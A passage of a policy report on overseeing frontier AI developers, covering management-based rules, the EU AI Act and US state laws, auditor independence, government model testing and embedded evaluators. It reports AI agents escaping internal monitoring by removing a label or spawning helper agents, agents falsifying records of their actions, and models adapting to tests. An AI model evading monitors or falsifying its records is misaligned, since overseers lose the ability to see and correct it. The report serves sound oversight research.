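A food regulator could set a rule about technique, such as telling every dairy to heat its milk to 72°C for 15 seconds. It could instead set a rule about outcomes, limiting the bacteria in a litre of finished milk and letting each dairy decide how to meet the limit. Or it could require each dairy to work out where contamination might enter, choose its own controls and keep records of them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this third kind of rule management-based regulation.

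They argued that the best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure results cheaply and whether the firms work in similar and stable ways.

| | Firms work alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Rules on technique or outcomes | Rules on outcomes |
| Results are hard to measure | Rules on technique | Rules on management |

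Frontier developers mostly belong in the bottom right cell. They change their methods from one model to the next, so a rule that required a particular method would soon be out of date. Their results are hard to measure because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test to cover, and because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also recommend management-based rules for AI, and they show how a rule that dictates technique can fail. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, and the ban might stop the developer from checking whether it does.

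Rules on outcomes still suit narrower problems. Coglianese and Crum would put a car's AI-assisted brakes through the same test as any other brakes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An official can often recognise such a system from what it offers, without knowing how it was trained.

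American meat inspection shows how a management rule works. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which rarely detects microbes. Under rules from 1996, each plant draws a flow chart of its process and identifies the hazards at every stage. The plant then marks the points where it can control those hazards, sets a limit for each point, and plans what to do if a reading goes over it. The plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and later find the plan inadequate.

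There is some evidence that these rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became compulsory. But researchers could detect those improvements only because they could count emissions and illnesses. Nobody can yet do the same for rare disasters caused by AI, so a planning rule for developers could fail for years without anyone noticing.

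A management rule can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but doesn't make them follow the plan. The state relies on firms to act when they discover that a cleaner process also saves money. That is too optimistic for a frontier AI developer, which may launch a model without following its plan if most of the harm would fall on other people.

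Even a company that follows its plan may overlook a danger. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, argues that the routines that make firms efficient also filter out information about risk, so well-meaning employees can miss a threat. For example, a team that alerts its managers only when a model performs badly has no routine for reporting a model that succeeds in a strange way. Bamberger thinks monitoring and threats of punishment do little to improve this kind of judgement. He cites a survey of company directors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, in which 45.9% said their organisations had no formal process for identifying risk. A duty to plan would at least require such companies to create one.

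### Starting with principles and hardening them into rules

Legislators also have to decide how precise a duty should be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that frontier regulation begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and become more specific as people learn what works. (They use "rules" only for specific duties, whereas rule-based monitoring includes checks against broad ones.)

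They argue that safety practices are still new and the risks change quickly, so a detailed rule written today could require the wrong thing. A fixed rule would also give developers less reason to invent better practices, though they employ many of the leading safety researchers and are best placed to do so. The companies are large enough to cope with some legal uncertainty.

Suppose a law requires developers to protect their model weights from theft but lets them choose how. In the first year, the agency finds that one company lets 400 employees copy the weights and another lets 12. It asks the first company to justify the difference. After a few years of such reviews, the agency knows which restrictions are practical and can set a numerical limit for all developers.

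This approach fails without a capable overseer. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining broad principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and an urgent effort to build up the regulator's expertise. A legislature that adopted only the principles would in effect let companies decide what the law means.

The argument is weakest on what an inexpert regulator can judge. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can assess a company's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. Both assumptions can be true, since a house buyer who knows nothing about building can see that a surveyor's report leaves out the roof. But she can't tell whether its section on the foundations is right, and an agency with few specialists has the same difficulty judging a developer's claim that its safeguards work. Schuett and colleagues suggest that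 regulators consult independent experts until they have their own, which helps if those experts don't depend on the developers for work.

Schuett and colleagues also accept that starting with specific rules and moving towards principles later can succeed. American nuclear regulation did this, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts. Schuett and colleagues would favour more specific rules for AI if policymakers could describe adequate safety measures, people outside the companies could improve those measures as well as the companies can, and legal certainty were a key aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold, but they said lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report.

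The laws that now apply to frontier developers impose some precise filing duties, which an agency with few experts can enforce, and much vaguer duties to manage risk.

### The duties in force and on their way

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, must also test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that a developer who releases such a model openly gets no exemption.

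These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have longer to comply. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, sets out much of the detail.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

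The AI Office's first requests for information fell into two groups, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers.

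Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Mondaq calls them legally binding and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request.

Officials need little expertise to request training summaries, because they can see on a company's website that the summary is missing. The answers to the safety questions are much harder to assess, because someone in Brussels has to read a description of a company's security and decide whether it is good enough. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Commissioner Virkkunen said it could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, Arab 48 reported.

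If the Commission opens formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, it could treat the summer's break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to the Bloomberg sources cited by Newsit. It would then be enforcing a management duty and would probably have to show what a competent risk assessment would have found, which is much harder than showing that a document is missing.

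California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model's weights. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The Attorney General can seek penalties if a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

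Enforcing AI companies' own safety commitments gives them a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises to pause training after a bad test result can break the law by continuing, but it can avoid most of that risk by promising only to "consider appropriate measures." Stricter enforcement will lead companies' lawyers to word these promises more carefully. An agency should therefore compare each new version of a company's framework with the last and ask why any commitment has disappeared.

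Publication lets other people make that comparison too. In *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, Carrigan and Harrington (2015) reviewed earlier research and found that disclosure can change firms' conduct when it supplements ordinary regulation by making violations public. Few customers will read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot, so most of the pressure on developers will have to come from researchers, journalists and investors.

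New York's register of large developers makes the other duties easier to enforce, because officials can't notice a missing filing from a company that isn't on any list. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California has chosen to regulate auditors through a registry. A registry can help exclude auditors who lack the necessary skill, but registered auditors may still depend for their income on the developers they audit.

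The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is different because nobody can enforce it. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists what it covers: internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

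| | What the company does | Who can check or penalise | Since or from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents its models; for the most capable, also tests them and manages risk | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publishes a framework and follows it; reports on each new model | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Registers; publishes a framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | January 2027 |
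| Illinois | Undergoes annual audits | Auditors | 2028 |
| White House accord | Sets up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power under the accord | September 2026 |

A voluntary accord can still be useful. It may get auditors into companies before a statute does, and a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might be liable for misleading its customers. But Carrigan and Harrington point out that industries often regulate themselves to dissuade an agency from imposing stricter rules. They found that some of the best evidence for voluntary programmes comes from cases where governments combined them with compulsory rules, and no such federal rules accompany the accord.

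### When a company complies and its system is still unsafe

Audits go out of date, as do companies' descriptions of their internal systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, partly because people change how they use a model. A law that requires one report per model misses most such changes.

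Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act rests on the unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption is weakest for AI agents, whose behaviour depends on the people and tools around them. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version, with a second AI agent as its "chief executive", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A regulator who read an accurate report on the trial in Anthropic's offices would have learned little about how the system behaved elsewhere.

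A measure can also lose its value because companies try to score well on it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, so the cars passed but polluted more on the road. The economist Charles Goodhart observed the same problem in monetary policy in 1975, and Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply the idea to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*.

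An AI developer can get a misleading test result without planning to. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that the training data accidentally included questions from several standard tests. A later model that scores higher on a public test may be more capable, or it may have seen the questions during training. Gasser and colleagues add that a model can adapt to test conditions without being instructed to.

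They would put an expiry date on every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless reviewers confirm it still measures what it should. They would also use several competing measures, because a single score can hide a model's growing weakness in one area behind an improvement in another. Regulators would look for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores or a gap between test results and what happens after release.

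Gasser and colleagues think that every metric will decay if companies optimise for it hard enough, but some will surely last longer than others. A developer can train on public exam questions much more easily than it can pretend there was no theft when others would discover one. Expiry dates also reduce the certainty that makes specific rules attractive. This is a problem for Schuett and colleagues' proposal, because each principle that an agency turns into a precise rule gives companies another fixed target. The agency would have to keep enough experts to revise its rules after writing them.

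Tests can also miss dangerous answers because they use a limited number of queries. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of completing a 100-query test without giving one. If the company can resubmit the model after a failure, the model will probably pass before long.

A provider can beat even a large test by mixing models, as Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, demonstrate. Suppose a regulator sorts answers into types A, B and C and has banned three models because of the proportions in which they produce them:

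| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First banned model | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Second banned model | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Third banned model | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Random mixture of all three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A provider that owns all three banned models answers each query with one of them, chosen at random. Over 3,000 queries, customers receive about 1,000 answers of each type. Any one of the banned models alone would give about 1,050 answers of each of two types and 900 of the third. With enough queries, a regulator that compares the answers with each banned model in turn will conclude that they match none of them, even though every answer came from a banned model.

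The regulator could close this loophole by also banning every mixture of banned models. But an honest provider might have a single model that produces the three types equally, and the wider ban would exclude it. A regulator that sees only the answers can't tell this provider from one that mixes banned models.

Singh and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. A scheme based only on observed results can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if all mixtures of non-compliant results are also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant results must also include its own boundary. Checklists often fail the first condition. If a law requires a model to be accurate for both men and women, a provider may be able to pass by mixing one model that is inaccurate for men with another that is inaccurate for women.

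The proof assumes that the regulator never looks inside the provider. An auditor who could examine how the provider routes queries to its models would discover the mixing at once.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report good news. Gujarat, a state in western India, required many polluting factories to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

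A two-year experiment, run with a regulator, covered 473 factories. At 233 of them, picked at random, auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers went back to these factories and repeated about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other 240 factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

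This is unusually good evidence, because the factories given the new system were chosen at random and the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with their own. We can't tell which change mattered most, since those factories got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together. The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish factories after an honest report, and without that power truthful audits might have changed very little.

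### What carries over to audits of AI developers

AI developers' relationship with their assessors partly resembles Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders who receive non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Nobody has shown that AI assessors falsify their findings as Gujarat's auditors did, but an assessor that needs another contract has a similar reason to be lenient.

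Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely more on what the company provides and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. That level requires auditors to have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole.

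The difference between the first two levels would have mattered in the Hugging Face attack. An audit of only the models OpenAI sold would have missed one of the two models involved, because it was not on sale. An audit of the whole company would also have covered how OpenAI isolated its agents during tests, although the auditor might still have missed the weakness.

Auditors take less on trust at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out significant deception by the developer. Neither level is feasible yet, so a regulator that receives a favourable audit today can't treat it as proof that the developer has hidden nothing important.

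Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A government could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, so that no auditor loses income for reporting problems. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such payment models. They also propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. If the audits in Illinois or under the White House accord let developers choose and pay their own auditors, regulators should expect some of the same problems Gujarat had.

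Random assignment is harder when there are only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. If only four organisations can do the work, and two already advise the company or its main rival, only two remain to choose from. The state could still choose the auditor, or change it every few years so that no auditor becomes too close to one client.

Rechecking works well for findings that can be verified directly, but badly for those that depend on judgement. Gujarat's engineers could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second AI auditor can check how many employees have access to a model's weights, or whether the company ran the tests it reported. But two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and no instrument can show which one is right. If an agency penalised auditors for disagreeing on such questions, it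 would encourage them to copy each other.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses automatically when the company changes the system too much. To enforce either arrangement, the overseer would sometimes have to repeat an auditor's test on the developer's model, so it would need staff who can run the test and a right of access to the model.

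## Proactive monitoring: testing and inspecting AI systems

An agency that can repeat an auditor's test can also run its own tests, without waiting for an audit or a complaint. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how a British government team has run such tests since November 2023. The institute wrote it before taking its present name in February 2025, so some details have probably changed.

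### A government evaluation from start to finish

The institute first decides which models to test. In its first year it focused on those likely to match or beat the best existing systems, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. For example, a small model trained mainly on biology might be dangerous even if it were behind the best systems in everything else.

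The institute then agrees with the developer on what access it will get. The public version of a model usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing that version alone mostly measures the refusals. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, the institute also wants a "helpful-only" version and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task). It asks to speak to the engineers who know the model best and to see the company's own test results. It may also ask the company not to log the test questions, to keep them out of future training data.

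The institute cannot test for everything, so it prioritizes risks that could do the most harm and areas where government has special knowledge, such as national security. It listed four areas: misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, AI systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards.

For each risk, the testers try to work out how a model's abilities could lead to real damage. If officials worried that a beginner could use a chatbot to attack a hospital's network, the testers would list the stages of such an attack, identify those that would normally stop a beginner, and write questions as a beginner would ask them. They might copy the wording from recorded conversations. They would need to cover several stages because the institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity.

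The institute uses four main kinds of test:

- **Automated questions.** Another language model marks the answers, using a marking scheme that experts wrote.
- **Agent tasks.** The model gets tools and has to complete a job in many steps, such as finding a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer.
- **Expert red-teaming.** Specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help from it or defeat its safeguards.
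- **Human studies.** Researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search.

Human studies give the best idea of how much difference a model makes to a real person, but they are slow. The institute therefore planned to start with quick tests and test further only if the results were worrying.

| Tier | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
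| Standard | Manual work to improve the model's performance, with some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human studies | Several weeks |

A company in a hurry to launch may not leave enough time for this sequence of tests. If the institute receives a model three weeks before release, running and reporting the light tests could take two of those weeks. If they found something worrying, one week would remain for standard tests that may need two, and the full red-teaming would finish after the release. The light tests can also miss a danger, in which case the later tests never start.

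To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts its report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make, before the model arrives. It also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, which would give it more time but require it to show that the final version behaves the same way.

A poor score may mean only that the testers used the model badly, so they try to draw out its full ability by rewording questions, giving it extra training and connecting it to software tools. They practise on one set of tasks and score the model on another, so that the practice doesn't inflate the score. Even so, the institute said it was a long way from being able to claim that its testers could get as much out of a model as a determined user might.

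The institute judges the results against human performance or against other models, and it tries to give partial marks. If a model completes seven of the ten steps in an attack, a pass-or-fail test would record the same failure as for a model that completed none. From a partial score, officials can see that the next version might succeed. The institute's long-term aim was to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the score.

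The institute reports its findings to the developer, before release if it can, so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. It was still working out how to share findings that touch on national security. The public learns less, partly because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. The institute also declined to certify any model as safe, because it thought the science was not yet developed enough to justify doing so.

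In 2026 the institute and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's Astra model was substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it did write. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites the result as a reason for concern, because developers catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The result gave the British government early notice that this safeguard may weaken as models improve. Because OpenAI took part in the work, the result isn't evidence that the institute can find things a developer would rather hide.

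### What different levels of access can establish

With black-box access, a tester can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's inner workings, such as the numbers each layer computes. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave to each word.

In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues measured how much the deeper kinds of access help an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

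They used the probes for three tasks. The first was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to catch a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. For example, an agency might ask about a poor loan applicant and receive the decision for a richer one. The third was to detect lies by four large language models.

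| Job | With outputs alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap between two groups | Fairly accurate, given enough queries and a large probe | More queries and a larger probe |
| Catch a substituted answer | No better than guessing | Seeing inside the model |
| Detect a lie | Good, with thousands of examples | Seeing the layer nearest the output |

Deeper access reduced the average error in estimating the gap between groups by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. With a large enough probe, more queries reduced that error by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor needs more outputs to estimate it more accurately.

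Goyal and colleagues scored the other two jobs by how often a probe would rank a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5 at catching substituted answers, however many queries they made. Full access added about 0.19 on average, but the probes still made many mistakes. An agency that suspects a developer of tampering with its answers therefore can't find out by sending more queries from outside.

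In lie detection, access to one layer inside the model helped more than a large increase in training data. Probes with access to the layer nearest the output scored 0.92 on average after training on 100 examples, while probes without it scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. Probes with both the layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing, except in one of the four models.

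These lie detectors worked much less well on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, with average scores falling from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. More training examples often made this problem slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the kind of lie they were trained on. An impressive test score could therefore badly mislead a regulator buying a lie detector.

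The first two jobs used classifiers with only five inputs, far simpler than a frontier model, and the lies came from a standard research dataset, so the exact figures may not carry over to real audits. But the differences between the jobs are a good reason for a law to state the purpose of an audit and base the auditor's access on it. A developer that wants to protect its model's internals could reasonably offer more queries instead to an auditor checking for bias, but more queries would be a poor substitute for an auditor looking for tampering.

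### Who should test, and how many people it takes

A government can employ its own testers, as Britain does, or supervise private ones. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine regimes divide auditing between public and private bodies. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

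They scored each regime on "criticality", which combines four factors:

| Factor | What they used to measure it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the technical standards and the share still in development |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Severity and likelihood in a national risk register |
| Cost of checking compliance | How invasive the audit has to be |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classifications |

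They rated each measure low, medium or high, worth one, two or three points. They did the same for market concentration, which they calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. For AI, they assumed two companies with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25, or 1,875. The figure for American accounting, which has many small firms, was 138.

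Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were both high. In nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, officials help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do most of the auditing, because there are too many devices for officials to examine each one and a faulty one usually does limited harm.

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of these regimes was effective, and they do not claim that criticality causes public involvement. Following hybrid governance theory, they assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation gives some reason to doubt how well they measured involvement. They count American officials as heavily involved at every stage of aircraft audits, yet the FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

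The nine cases are the basis for a three-step method of assigning auditors. An agency first asks how critical an audit is, and reserves critical audits for public bodies or state-appointed auditors. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently, and how many audits there will be. Finally, it picks the auditors whose strengths fit those answers.

Different audits of the same developer can call for different auditors. Public testers should be directly involved in testing whether a model with its safeguards off could help someone make a biological weapon, because the danger is severe, the method is unsettled and the results could help a criminal. A private firm under public supervision could check whether the company has a working risk-management procedure, as auditors in other industries routinely do. Stein and colleagues would also leave standard black-box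 tests to private firms.

A government can get clear advice from their method only if it has already decided how dangerous AI is. Averaged over all their factors, accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. For advanced AI they gave a range from 1.7 to 2.86. At the bottom of that range, AI looks more like an industry in which private auditors do most of the auditing, and at the top it scores higher than nuclear cybersecurity.

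The same uncertainty affects their estimates of staff. They took the number of people who work on audits at each American agency and scaled it to the American AI industry's estimated 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The table gives five of their cases.

| Regime | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists | When the agency can get information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
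| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | On suspicion |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | On suspicion |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of staff if AI remains critical and concentrated. They call the figures rough. The weakest part is the scaling from 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity to at least 1,250, which assumes that the need for auditors grows with an industry's revenue, even though a developer whose sales double doesn't necessarily have twice as many models to test.

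Counting the work involved gives a similar figure. Stein and colleagues assumed that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen people, so an agency examining eight threats at once in one developer's model might need 96. Britain's institute, with more than 100 technical staff, could just about do that for one company at a time if its staff did nothing else. The American center's budget of $10 million a year would pay 200 people $50,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

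An agency that tests models itself also learns how to test them. Stein and colleagues write that public bodies in aviation and medicine used years of access to develop standard methods, and could then hand more of the work to private auditors. A government that starts with private auditors may never learn enough to supervise them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators, public or private, have tested models through a remote connection. They can learn a lot about a model that way but very little about how the company uses and guards it. In March 2026, a METR employee instead spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents.

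The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. METR found that an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting, which removed the label. The monitoring also missed the helper agents that an agent can start. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought the labelling flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic itself had not known about several of the weaknesses.

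METR's next visit, made with Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, showed how a company can limit an inspection even after letting the inspectors in. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI agreed to seven questions in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The visit was planned for two days but took six. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that could falsify the record of their actions. Analysing the material with AI cost roughly $400,000.

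On 12 September 2026, Amodei went well beyond such visits by promising an outside team continuing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and the same kind of permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations. These organisations should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

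The first arrangements followed within about two months.

| Evaluator | Company | Size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run |
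| Goodfire | OpenAI | Length not given | Models during training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR team on 15 October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague. The team cannot see customers' data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can black out passages in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR may tell the public if it thinks the company has removed too much.

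OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe projects with a fixed length and subject. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

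OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an engineer who wants to describe a problem her manager has ignored, because she would have to do so with the company's knowledge. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers of Apollo's report should be able to tell whether the team found nothing wrong or had no chance to look.

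Goodfire's work will be useful to OpenAI, but it is only partly oversight. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Charnock and colleagues ask for considerably more than either company has announced. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models remain aligned from training through to use. The evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, stay permanently, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If a company refused a request for information, it would have to give its reasons.

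Charnock and colleagues favour a permanent inspector presence because AI companies' internal systems change so quickly that a six-week review soon goes out of date. Other industries already have this arrangement. American slaughterhouses need a federal inspector present, each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and officials work continuously inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Because inspectors may grow too close to the people they see every day, Charnock and colleagues suggest that inspectors who don't work at the company should review the findings.

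Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits to see normal conditions rather than prepared ones. Surprise is difficult at an AI developer, where a visitor may first need vetting, a company laptop and an escort. A team of inspectors permanently based at the developer avoids most of that problem because its members already have passes.

One proposed safeguard for nervous developers is an exit clause that would let a company withdraw from a review before the evaluators publish. This would probably do more harm than good, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad, leaving the public with mainly favourable reports. If a government relies on such reviews, it should at least require any company that withdraws to say so publicly.

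Embedded evaluators also don't automatically help a regulator. They work under a contract with the developer, and a regulator that waits for a quarterly report could learn of a serious danger three months late. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take urgent concerns to a senior employee, then to the board, and to a government body if those steps fail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

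### Refusals, late tests and accidents

A company can refuse testing by Britain's institute or the American center, or it can offer a model it feels confident about and withhold a more worrying one. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. The EU's AI Office relies less on companies' goodwill, but by November 2026 it had not used its power to evaluate models.

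Testing just before release is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development, and that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

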